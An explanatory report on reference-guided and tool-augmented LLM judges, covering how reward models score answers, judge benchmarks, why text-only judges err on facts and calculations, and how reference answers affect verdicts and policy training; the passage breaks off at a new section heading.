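# Reference-guided and tool-augmented generative reward models

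## What are reference-guided and tool-augmented judges?

A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that reads an answer from another language model, writes an assessment of it, and ends with a score or a preference. Many judges receive only the question and the answer. A reference-guided judge also receives a reference answer from a person, a dataset or another model, and compares the answer with it. A tool-augmented judge can run a program, such as a code interpreter or a search engine, and read the result before giving a verdict.

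Those verdicts matter most in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind assistants such as ChatGPT, the model being trained is called the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a loop in which the policy writes answers to a set of prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights based on the scores. If the reward model gives wrong answers high scores, the policy learns to produce more of them. Reward models are also useful outside training. In best-of-N selection, a system samples N answers to one question and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers also compare finished models using judges instead of human graders, who are slow and expensive.

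### Scores and written verdicts

The older design is the scalar reward model, which outputs a single number and no text. Its builders attach a small linear layer to a language model, and that layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a score s(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. They then train it on pairs of answers in which a person or a program has marked one as the better. The usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to preferences:

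P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training widens the gap between the better and the worse answer until the formula fits the marked preferences as closely as possible. Because only the gap matters, adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions. A score of 3.1 on its own therefore does not mean that an answer is right, and it comes with no reasons that anyone could check.

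A judge is an ordinary language model with instructions, so it needs no extra layer. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early evaluation of chat models. It instructs the judge to compare two answers on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, explain its choice briefly, disregard the answers' length and order, and end with a fixed code for the first answer, the second or a tie, which software can then extract. Writing out the assessment makes outside help practical, because the judge can pause partway through to run a calculation. A scalar reward model in its plain form writes nothing, so it has no point at which to do this.

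*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the three judge formats. A pointwise judge receives a prompt and one answer and returns a score. A pairwise judge, the most common format, receives two answers and picks the better one. A listwise judge receives more than two and returns the best. Training a policy requires a score for every answer, which a pointwise judge supplies directly, while a listwise judge can do best-of-N selection in a single pass.

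### What enters the judge's context

A language model draws on its parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can recall from its weights, and its context, which is the text in front of it as it writes. A text-only judge has only the question x and the answer y in its context, so it must get everything else from its weights. If the question is "What is 17 × 24?" and the answer is "418", the judge can't grade the answer unless it can do the multiplication itself.

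A reference-guided judge has a reference answer r in its context, so its verdict depends on r as well as the prompt x and the response y. If r is 408 and the answer in y is 418, the judge can notice that the two differ without solving the problem. However, an error in r can make the verdict wrong.

A common borderline case is a judge that writes its own reference answer. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2024) tests one such judge, from Arena-Hard, which is prompted to answer the question itself before analysing the two candidates. This may well help, since the model solves the problem before it reads anyone else's attempt. But the same model produces both the reference and the verdict, so the reference adds no outside information.

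Tools work differently, because the new information arrives while the judge is writing. A tool call is a piece of text, such as a few lines of Python or a search query, that the software around the model recognises and passes to a program. The software then pastes the program's output into the context and the model carries on from there. Xu and colleagues built TIR-Judge, a judge that they trained to run Python in this way, and they describe its work as a loop. In step k the judge writes some reasoning tₖ and some code cₖ, an interpreter I executes the code, and the history h grows by all three pieces:

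oₖ = I(cₖ), hₖ = hₖ₋₁ ⊕ tₖ ⊕ cₖ ⊕ oₖ

Here oₖ is the output and ⊕ means "followed by". The next step starts from the longer history, so the judge can react to a surprising output or write a second check. The loop ends when the judge gives its verdict.

Their opening example shows how one turn of the loop can reverse a verdict. A user requests a poem of at least 350 words about eucalyptus trees, and a model writes one. A text-only judge incorrectly states that the poem has 392 words and therefore meets the requirement. The tool-augmented judge runs a line of Python that splits the poem at every space and counts the pieces. The output is 321, so the judge concludes that the poem is too short.

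Xu and colleagues print only the beginning of the poem, so the example illustrates the error but doesn't show how often such errors happen. In a fuller version of the example, the tool-augmented judge reads the text to check that it is in verse and about eucalyptus, and uses Python only to check the length. Tool-augmented judges typically divide the work this way. Code can count words, but it can't determine whether a poem is good, and the judge decides what to count.

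Xu and colleagues (2025) give a second, pairwise example in an earlier version of the paper. The prompt calls for a letter to a friend, written entirely in capitals, with the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge's code finds 58 capital O's in response A and 60 in response B, but also finds lower-case text in B, so the judge prefers A. Qwen3-8B, an open model judging without tools, counts 23 O's in A and 20 in B and fails both. It then picks B, saying that B has more O's, which contradicts its own count.

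Judges with either kind of help are grounded: their verdicts draw on a reference or a tool result as well as on parametric knowledge. Nothing stops a developer from supplying both. TIR-Judge, though, never sees a reference answer when it judges, and Xu and colleagues set it apart on that account from what they call the verification setting, in which the reference forms part of the input. (Other researchers use "verifier" more loosely.)

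### Testing a judge

Judges make two kinds of mistakes, whether or not they are grounded. A false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts, like the 321-word poem, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. To count either, researchers run the judge on answers that they have already labelled as correct or wrong by some other means. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with the labels.

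Accuracy can be misleading when most answers are wrong. If 90 out of 100 answers are wrong, a judge that rejects everything is 90% accurate and has no false positives, but it also rejects all ten correct answers, and a policy trained on its verdicts would learn nothing. Pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one avoids this problem, because a judge that picks the wrong one both accepts an incorrect answer and rejects a correct one. Most benchmarks for judges therefore consist of pairs or small groups of answers and report accuracy alone. They can also test pointwise judges, which score each answer separately, by checking whether the correct answer gets the higher score.

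Four benchmarks come up again and again.

- *RewardBench* (2024) consists of trios, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, from chat, reasoning and safety.
- Its successor, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts in six domains and mostly sets one correct answer among three incorrect ones, which lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%.
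- JudgeBench, from Tan and colleagues, has 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.
- PPE Correctness is the half of a larger benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, that deals with checkable tasks; *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) puts it at 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, from existing tests of exam knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, instruction following and programming.

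JudgeBench is built so that judges can't easily guess the better answer from its style. Tan and colleagues had one strong model, GPT-4o, answer each question several times, and kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Both answers in a pair therefore come from the same model and read much alike. Each judge compares every pair twice, with the order swapped, and gets no credit for that pair if it picks a different answer the second time. A judge that picked at random each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero.

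The labels can also be wrong. For factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had two language models assess each answer, kept the label only where the two agreed, and spot-checked the results by hand. For instructions such as "answer without the letter u", they used small programs. Tan and colleagues found that the automatic checkers for their source datasets had marked some correct answers as wrong because of trivial formatting issues, so they used a second model to filter those out. Benchmarks for judges therefore rely partly on references, programs and other judges, and a measured accuracy of 80% means 80% agreement with labels produced in these ways.

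Scores also depend on the judging format and the benchmark. In the 2025 results of Xu and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, without tools, scored 61.9% on PPE Correctness when it rated answers one at a time and 74.8% when it saw both answers together. The three scalar reward models in the same comparison scored between 54.7% and 66.7%. On RewardBench 2, however, Malik and colleagues found that a scalar model with 8 billion parameters came first at 84.1%, ahead of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. Gemini did far better on mathematics (89.8% against 77.6%) but worse on safety and on keeping to the topic. Written assessments seem to have an advantage when judging an answer requires working something out, as it does for nearly all of PPE Correctness.

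Older results also need care, because newer models can score much higher. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on JudgeBench. A year later, Xu and colleagues published scores of 56.6% for GPT-4o and 75.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, again without tools.

Even a current score is only a rough guide to how well a judge will train a policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the paper that introduced PPE, reports that among top models, RewardBench scores correlate negatively with the quality of the policy after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that their newer benchmark tracks best-of-N selection well, but that RLHF results can be much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. They advise against simply choosing the top-ranked model.

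### Judging tool calls is a different task

Tool-augmented reward models are easily confused with reward models that grade tool use. Many language models now act as agents that book, search and calculate by calling outside functions, and those calls have to be graded. A reward model can grade them without calling any tools itself.

Two separate papers called *ToolRM* train reward models to grade agents' tool calls. Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) train scalar models that take in the list of available functions, the conversation and the agent's call, and return one number. Their benchmark has 1,500 requests, each with a correct and an incorrect call. The mistakes are often small, such as setting the number of players in a game to 5 instead of 6, and the reward model has to detect them from the text alone because it runs nothing. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) build a dataset of 30,000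 preference pairs for the same task and use it to train both generative and scalar-type models. The generative ones are full judges that write critiques, but they are "tool" reward models only because they grade tool calls. TIR-Judge, by contrast, grades poems, proofs and programs, and makes tool calls itself.

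## Why do judges that only read an answer make mistakes about facts and calculations?

Suppose a text-only judge gets the earlier question "What is 17 × 24?" with an answer that now shows its working: 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 78, so the total is 418. The second product should be 68. A judge could miss this error for any of three reasons.

- It doesn't know the answer. The judge can't multiply reliably, so it has nothing to compare 418 with.
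- It follows the text in front of it. The judge could find 408 on its own, but it reads along with the answer and repeats the wrong 78.
- It judges by style. The judge checks very little and approves the answer because the steps look tidy and confident.

All three produce the same false positive, so the verdict alone isn't enough to tell which one happened. The remedies differ, because a judge that doesn't know the answer must get it from another source, while a judge that is led along by the text may only need to solve the problem before reading further.

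Missing knowledge is the simplest cause and, for facts, the hardest to overcome by reasoning. A judge can't work out someone's date of birth the way it can sometimes work out a multiplication it has never seen. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lists recent events, rare entities and specialised domains as areas where a judge may lack knowledge, and warns that these gaps can stop it from telling a correct answer from a plausible fabrication.

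### GPT-4-Turbo marks competition problems

In *LiveBench*, a benchmark that scores answers against known solutions, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether a model that struggles to solve a hard problem also struggles to tell if a given answer to it is right. Their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, which read one answer at a time without a reference. They prompted it to consider only correctness, identify and correct any mistakes, and finish with a 1 for correct or a 0 for incorrect. Half of the answers came from GPT-4-Turbo itself and half from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

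The problems came from two American school competitions (AMC 12 and the harder AIME), a British one (SMC), and a set of zebra puzzles. A zebra puzzle gives clues about people standing in a row, such as which of them likes garlic, and the solver must deduce one fact about one person. The last column of the table below shows the error rate of a judge that reads nothing and always gives whichever verdict is right more often, calculated from the share of correct answers.

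| Problems | Answers from | Correct answers | GPT-4-Turbo's error rate | Error rate of a constant verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 12 | GPT-4-Turbo | 54.0% | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| AMC 12 | Claude 3 Opus | 56.0% | 38.8% | 44.0% |
| AIME | GPT-4-Turbo | 13.8% | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| AIME | Claude 3 Opus | 6.9% | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| SMC | GPT-4-Turbo | 70.6% | 35.3% | 29.4% |
| SMC | Claude 3 Opus | 58.8% | 29.4% | 41.2% |
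| Zebra puzzles | GPT-4-Turbo | 38.0% | 42.0% | 38.0% |
| Zebra puzzles | Claude 3 Opus | 34.0% | 46.0% | 34.0% |

In five of the eight rows, GPT-4-Turbo made more errors than the constant verdict. Even its lowest error rate, 10.3%, makes it look more reliable than it was. The percentages imply 29 AIME problems, of which Claude 3 Opus solved two. GPT-4-Turbo accepted both correct answers and three wrong ones, so a policy trained on these verdicts would have received more rewards for errors than for solutions.

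By the same arithmetic, GPT-4-Turbo accepted 58% of its own wrong answers to the zebra puzzles and 48% of Claude's. We would expect this gap if a judge tends to repeat the mistakes it makes as a solver, but with about 50 puzzles it could easily be due to chance.

Missing knowledge doesn't explain all of these errors. GPT-4-Turbo answered 12 of the 17 SMC problems correctly, but as a judge it then rejected four of those 12 answers. Some of the 12 may have been lucky guesses, since the SMC is multiple choice, but producing a correct answer evidently didn't guarantee recognising it. White and colleagues concluded that language models were unsuitable as judges of hard mathematics and logic, though they called the study preliminary and noted that a more tailored prompt might change the result. The samples are also small, so the study is best read as evidence of how one 2024 model behaved.

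### Verdicts that follow the writing

If judges respond to style, we should be able to predict their verdicts without doing any mathematics. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to do this in *From Calculation to Adjudication*. They had eight open models solve problems from three mathematics datasets and then judge pairs of each other's solutions. When only one solution was correct, the best judge, Qwen 2 72B, picked it 86% of the time on school word problems and 80% on competition problems. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters picked it only about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) also found little benefit from a small judge. They used one with 7 billion parameters to choose among sampled answers to 500 school word problems, and it got 56.8% right, compared with 55.8% for taking the most common answer.

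The judges' accuracy depended heavily on which models had written the solutions. In a later version of the experiment with newer models, Llama 3.1 70B picked the correct solution 94.6% of the time on competition problems that Qwen 2.5 14B had solved and the much smaller Gemma 2 2B had not. When Gemma 2 2B was right and Llama 3.1 70B itself was wrong, Llama picked the correct solution only 14.5% of the time. Random guessing would score 25%, because the judge could also call both solutions correct or both incorrect. Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly and that judges respond to the writing. But in the second case the judge had written the wrong solution itself, so it may have repeated its own mistake.

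To examine style more directly, they trained small classifiers to predict each verdict from the text the judge had read. In the first version, word frequencies alone predicted about 60% of the verdicts, and a small language model called RoBERTa predicted 64% to 68%. In the later version, simple features such as sequences of parts of speech predicted about 70% to 75%.

That is weaker evidence against the judges than it sounds. Judges in the later version called both solutions correct 50% to 55% of the time, so a classifier that always guessed "both correct" would predict about half of their verdicts. Style also correlates with correctness. If stronger models write differently and are right more often, even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the writing.

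Stephan and colleagues also altered the solutions to see whether the verdicts changed. First they swapped the final results of the two solutions without changing the working. The four larger judges kept their original verdict in 71% to 79% of cases, though a judge that read the working carefully and ignored the last line could do the same. Next they replaced every number with an X, which makes it impossible to check a calculation. Between 55% and 68% of usable verdicts stayed the same, perhaps partly because the judges were assessing the method, which remains visible without the numbers. The results suggest that style influenced these judges, but less than the 70% figure implies.

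### Judging code without running it

Code allows a cleaner test, because a program contains nearly everything a judge needs to decide whether it works. Nothing depends on a rare fact. The judge has to trace what the code would do, which is a long calculation. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, assembled 5,352 pairs from programming-contest problems and had 26 judges pick the better response in each pair without executing anything. The pairs cover three tasks:

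- writing a program, where one program passes every unit test and the other fails at least one;
- repairing a program, where the judge also sees the faulty code and its error message;
- writing a unit test, where the judge has to decide which of two tests states the right output for its input.

Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and Jiang and colleagues averaged the two results, so guessing scores 50%. The biggest difference was between "thinking" models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet without thinking averaged 59.1% across the tasks, while Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking averaged 79.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 82.1%. Size and special training mattered less. Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose thinking model, scored 65.6%, ahead of two 70-billion-parameter models trained specifically as judges (about 56% each).

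Gemini 2.5 Pro still got almost one pair in five wrong. When judging newly written programs, it scored about 99% on the pairs labelled easy and 62% on the hard ones. Jiang and colleagues sorted the pairs by how many strong judges had got them right, so the hard group consists partly of pairs that strong judges had already got wrong, and its scores are low by construction.

Judges did much worse when they scored programs one at a time, which policy training often requires. On a scale from 1 to 5, Qwen3-32B gave the working program a higher score than the broken one in 39% of pairs, a lower score in 11%, and the same score in 49%. When it compared the two programs directly, it picked the working one about 75% of the time.

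The benchmark also measured the effect of superficial cues. Swapping the order of the two responses changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points, even though the code stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Removing comments from the code, which doesn't change what it does, lowered average accuracy by about one point. These judges therefore seem to have had much more trouble tracing the program than ignoring its presentation.

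A higher score on an older benchmark also doesn't mean that a judge will evaluate new answers accurately. Gemini 2.5 Pro is nearly perfect on the coding pairs in JudgeBench, whose answers came from GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues generated their answers with stronger models, and the errors were subtler. As policies improve, judges must also improve to keep the same error rate.

### Marking students' exam answers

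Even recent judges appear to be poor at marking mathematics. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu et al., 2026) compared the marks of four judges with those of expert markers on 224 students' answers to 14 high-school exam problems. The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, gave exactly the expert's mark on 37.9% of answers, followed by Gemini 3 Pro (37.7%), GPT-5.2 (33.9%) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (25.9%). Even Qwen 3.5 Plus was off by two marks or more on 26.3% of answers. When a second person re-marked 50 answers, the two humans agreed exactly on 82% and never differed by two marks.

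However, each of these judges received the problem, a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme along with the student's answer, so in this report's terms they were reference-guided. Current models also solve problems of this kind almost perfectly. The study therefore tests whether a judge applies a marking standard as a teacher would, and it provides very little evidence about the effects of missing knowledge.

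Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's mark was off by at least two. In 26 of them, the difference came from how many marks to deduct for a mistake, often because the judge gave partial credit after a calculation error where the expert gave none. In another 20, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual layout. A judge can make all of these mistakes even when it has the right answer.

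Judges also seem to have some difficulty following how students reason. Gemini 3 Pro matched the experts 67.6% of the time on solutions that language models wrote to the same problems, 30 percentage points more than on the students' work. Untidy presentation explains little of this. Mao and colleagues rewrote 72 inaccurately marked answers in a standard format while keeping the reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro was still at least two marks off on 89% of them. Showing the judge two marked examples from the same problem didn't raise agreement with the experts above 40% for either Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen 3.5 Plus.

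### Which errors shrink as models improve

Few published results cover the newest judges. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tests some of them on explanations that language models give for denying a request. A judge reads the case and the explanation, then rates whether changing exactly the facts the explanation names would get the request allowed. An exact check supplies the true outcome. GPT-6 Luna rated an explanation that would work above one that wouldn't 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemma-4-31B did so 92% of the time, and Qwen3.8-27B only 67%. Judges of similar size and age can evidently differ a lot in how well they work out a consequence, and the exact check was needed to find out which ones did it well.

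The wording of the question also mattered. All three judges also rated whether the stated reasons were correct, and those ratings barely predicted whether the advice would work (56% to 62%), even when they came from GPT-6 Luna. The ratings may still have been correct, since a reason can be true without being the only obstacle.

Of the three causes, the inability to work out an answer has diminished the most. Thinking models bring large gains on code, and GPT-6 Luna's result also suggests this improvement. These judges still make errors on long or subtle problems, but GPT-4-Turbo's record on school competitions doesn't indicate what a current frontier judge can calculate.

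Judges are probably also misled by the answer's text less often than before, since a judge that solves the problem first has its own result to compare with the answer. The evidence is indirect. Early experiments with MT-Bench showed that a wrong answer could lead a judge to make the same mistake, but none of the newer experiments separates this effect from a simple inability to solve the problem. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, GPT-6 Luna's ratings of an explanation's overall quality picked out working advice 94% of the time when it had just answered the question about the outcome, and 89% of the time when it rated quality alone. Working something out first seems to help even a strong judge.

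Style seems to influence the best judges less, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments stay steady when the order of the answers changes. It is unclear how much style still influences the newest models, because the detailed tests used models from 2024 and 2025.

A newer model has usually learned more facts, and its training data ends later, so each release closes some of the gaps in a judge's knowledge. But a judge still needs a source for facts it hasn't learned, such as who won an election after its training data ends or what an obscure company's accounts contain, because it can't work these out through better reasoning.

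## How much does a reference answer improve a judge?

How much a reference answer helps depends partly on who wrote it: the judge itself, a person or a stronger model.

### References that the judge writes

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues noticed in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve. In one problem, a man buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. The total is $280, but the two answers GPT-4 was comparing gave $115 and $295. GPT-4 worked out the three subtotals correctly ($100, $90 and $90) but added them up to $295, as in the second answer. When given only the question, it answered $280.

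One remedy was a chain-of-thought prompt, in which GPT-4 was instructed to solve the problem step by step before comparing the answers, but with both answers already in its context. The other was a reference-guided method, in which GPT-4 first solved the problem in a separate call without seeing either answer, then received its own solution as a reference along with the two answers.

The test used ten mathematics questions with answers from two small models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 20 verdicts. A verdict counted as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times (70%) with the default prompt, six times (30%) with chain of thought, and three times (15%) with its own solution as the reference.

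No new information enters in the reference-guided version, but GPT-4 solves the problem under different conditions. If x is the question, y the answer under review, r the judge's own solution and v the verdict, the two methods are:

chain of thought: r ~ p(r | x, y), then v ~ p(v | x, y, r)

separate reference: r ~ p(r | x), then v ~ p(v | x, y, r)

Here "~" means "sampled from". Both methods produce the verdict in the same way. With chain of thought, however, y influences r, so a mistake in the answer can carry over into the judge's solution, and the judge then finds that the two agree. This happened when GPT-4 judged answers to a problem about how many integers n satisfy |n + 5| < 10. There are 19, from −14 to 4. One of the answers had the right range but gave the count as 20. GPT-4 copied that answer's working, including the miscount, despite being prompted to solve the problem independently.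 When asked the problem separately, it got 19.

The experiment is so small that the difference between six failures and three could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that a separate reference beats chain of thought. The drop from 14 to three is harder to dismiss as chance, although the 20 verdicts cover only ten questions. Zheng and colleagues also counted only false positives, so we can't tell whether the reference made GPT-4 reject more correct answers.

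### When the judge's own answer is wrong

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with 11 judges from the Llama, Mistral, Gemini and Gemma families. Three other models answered questions from several benchmarks, including 1,400 from MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Each judge marked every answer correct or incorrect, once with chain of thought and once with its own earlier answer as the reference.

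With chain of thought, the judges were too generous. On MMLU Pro, the share of answers they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points too high. They often accepted wrong answers even to questions they had solved themselves, where their F1 scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.75. F1 combines the share of wrong answers a judge catches with the share of its rejections that are justified. Every answer in this group is wrong, so every rejection is justified, and an F1 of 0.46 presumably means that the judge caught about 30% of the wrong answers. When the judges used their own answers as references, the scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.97. By the same calculation, the best judge then caught about 94%.

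On questions that the judge had answered wrongly, self-written references made the verdicts worse. A simplified model shows why. Suppose that a judge accepts every answer that matches its reference and rejects the rest. It solves a share a of the questions, a share c of the answers under review are correct, and a wrong reference matches a wrong answer with probability m. If these are independent:

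accuracy = a + (1 − a)(1 − c)(1 − m)

The term a covers the questions the judge solved, where all its verdicts are right. The rest covers cases where the reference and the answer are both wrong but differ, so the judge is right to reject the answer, but for a bad reason. If half the answers are correct and m is 20%, a judge that solves 90% of the questions gives the right verdict 94% of the time, and one that solves 60% does so 76% of the time.

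In this model, the judge rejects every correct answer to a question it got wrong. That would be a serious problem in training, because the policy would lose its reward whenever it solved something the judge couldn't. Real judges, however, may revise their answers after reading a better solution, or ignore a reference they judge to be wrong, and Lin and colleagues' prompt told them to solve the problem again before comparing. On MMLU Pro, the self-written reference worked better than chain of thought for judges that could answer more than half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets.

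Their main measure was the correlation between whether a judge solved a question and whether it gave the right verdict on someone else's answer, controlling for whether that answer was correct. On MMLU Pro, the correlation was between 0.13 and 0.29 with chain of thought, and between 0.41 and 0.59 with self-written references. They conclude that developers who use the method can choose a judge by how well it solves the questions. This seems sensible, but a higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean more accurate verdicts, because a judge that always graded against its own answers, even when they were wrong, would also have a high correlation.

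### References written by people

A judge model that lacks a fact needs a reference that contains it. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) uses the more traditional approach of giving the judge a gold-standard answer or a response from a stronger model.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, studied human-written references in finance, where specialised knowledge matters. Their benchmark, BFF-Bench, contains questions about, for example, the differences between the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting one company's stake in another. People labelled 1,200 language model responses for correctness, and the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with those labels.

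Krumdick and colleagues found that judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Human-written references greatly improved the judges' agreement with human labels, and a weaker judge with better references did better than a stronger judge with worse ones. This gives developers a reason to consider spending money on references before paying for a larger judge. The cost may be easier to justify in training than it sounds, because a policy typically writes many answers to each prompt, while an expert has to write the reference only once.

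A good reference does not guarantee accurate grading. In *RealMath-Eval*, judges often disagreed with the expert's marks even though they had a reference solution.

### References for open-ended tasks

A request for a summary or a letter can have many good responses, so a reference is only one example of a good response. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested whether such an example still helps a judge. Eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters chose the better of two responses, using pairs from five datasets labeled with human preferences. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote the references.

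Shi and colleagues thought that earlier prompts gave judges a reference without explaining what to do with it, so they wrote two new ones.

- RefEval presents the reference as a successful response. It tells the judge to check facts against it, compare how closely each response matches it, and discourage material that goes beyond it.
- RefMatch tells the judge to choose whichever response is more similar to the reference, in meaning and style.

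They also wrote a new prompt without a reference as a fairer baseline. The table compares these prompts with ones based on LLMBar, an earlier benchmark for judges.

| Prompt | Who wrote the reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | No reference | 72.3% |
| LLMBar with a reference | The judge | 73.3% |
| LLMBar with a reference | GPT-4o | 74.0% |
| Shi and colleagues' baseline | No reference | 73.7% |
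| RefMatch | GPT-4o | 77.7% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o | 79.1% |

Adding GPT-4o's answer to the LLMBar prompt raised accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points, and using the judge's own answer instead gave more than half of that gain. The reference helped much more once the prompt explained how to use it. RefEval beat Shi and colleagues' own baseline by 5.4 points. This is a closer comparison than the 6.8-point lead over the original LLMBar prompt that they emphasise, because some of that lead comes from better general instructions.

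Weak judges gained the most. Compared with that baseline, RefEval raised Mistral Nemo from 63.7% to 73.2% and Mistral 7B from 61.2% to 69.6%. Llama 3.1 70B barely changed (85.6% to 85.9%), and Qwen 2.5 14B did slightly worse with the reference (83.3% to 82.4%). Agreement between the judges also rose, from 76.6% to 81.4% of comparisons. Greater agreement isn't necessarily an improvement, because an error in the reference can lead several judges to the same wrong answer.

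GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge rose from 86.8% to 87.6% when it used references it had written itself. To improve much, a strong judge probably needs a reference better than any it could write. Shi and colleagues gave several frontier judges human-edited references on a set of pairs designed to mislead, and every judge became more accurate. GPT-4o's references will probably help today's frontier judges less than they helped these 11 models, most of which date from 2024.

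### Training a policy with reference-guided verdicts

Shi and colleagues then tested whether better verdicts produced better policies. They used two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B, and 60,000 instructions from the public dataset UltraFeedback. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, wrote a reference answer to each instruction for about $40 in total.

Training had two stages. Each model first learned to imitate the references directly. It then wrote five new answers to every instruction and acted as its own judge, comparing all ten possible pairs with the reference in view. The best and worst answers formed a training pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as a scalar reward model, but calculates the score from the policy itself:

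s(x, y) = β log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

Here p is the policy in training, p₀ is the policy at the start of this stage, and β controls how close training keeps p to p₀. An answer's score rises as p becomes more likely to write it relative to p₀. DPO widens the gap in score between the better answer and the worse one.

The table shows results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a GPT-4-class judge compares the policy's answers with GPT-4's. Every row after the first applies DPO to the model trained on the references, and these rows differ only in the source of the preferences. ROUGE is an old formula that counts overlapping words between an answer and the reference, and ArmoRM is a trained reward model.

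| Source of preferences | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Self-judging, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Self-judging with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Most of the improvement over imitation came from self-judging, which worked well even without references. Adding references brought a further 2.3 to 5.6 points, though the smallest gain, for Qwen on Arena-Hard, is within the margin of error. A small model judging its own answers did about as well as ArmoRM, which is impressive because the small model needed no one to label preferences. The references were still useful after the model had trained on them.

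Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment for Llama with weaker references, from GPT-4o-mini. RefEval beat reference-free judging by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval (44.4 against 42.6) and by 16.6 on Arena-Hard (58.3 against 41.7). These results suggest that references can help without coming from a frontier model, but the gains are too uneven to show by how much. Both benchmarks also use language models as judges, so people might not prefer the trained policies by the same margin.

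### Good answers that differ from the reference

A reference could also make a judge unfair to a good answer that takes a different approach. RefEval discourages anything that goes beyond the reference, so a response could lose for making a useful extra point. RefMatch is riskier still because it judges similarity in style as well as meaning.

The results for GPT-4o suggest that the risk is real. Its average accuracy was 84.6% with RefMatch, compared with 86.9% with the LLMBar prompt, which has no reference. On LLMBar-Natural, one of the five datasets, its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 92.5%. GPT-4o was evidently better at recognising a good response than at finding the one most like its own answer. RefMatch still helped the weaker judges, presumably because similarity to GPT-4o's answer was a better guide than their own judgement.

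Using several references might make a judge less likely to reject good answers, since an answer that differs from one reference may resemble another. Shi and colleagues combined verdicts based on several references, but this raised RefEval's accuracy only from 78.2% to 78.9% on the four datasets they used. We might expect a larger gain if a single reference often led judges to reject good answers. But references from language models can be very similar, so the ones in this test may not have varied much.

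References also substantially improved the results of trained policies on coding and mathematics, for both Llama and Qwen. On creative tasks, Llama still gained considerably but Qwen gained less. Shi and colleagues suggest that using a reference well is harder on open-ended tasks, and that Qwen hadn't had enough training to do so.

None of these experiments measures the unfairness directly. That would take a separate accuracy figure for pairs in which people prefer the response that is less like the reference. The overall averages can't show it, because a judge could become much better at spotting factual errors while becoming less fair to unusual answers. *RevisEval* (2025) instead adapts the reference to the response before the judge compares them. In mathematics, the judge can allow for different methods by comparing only the final results, but it then has to recognise when two results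 are the same.

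## How do graders decide whether an answer matches the reference?

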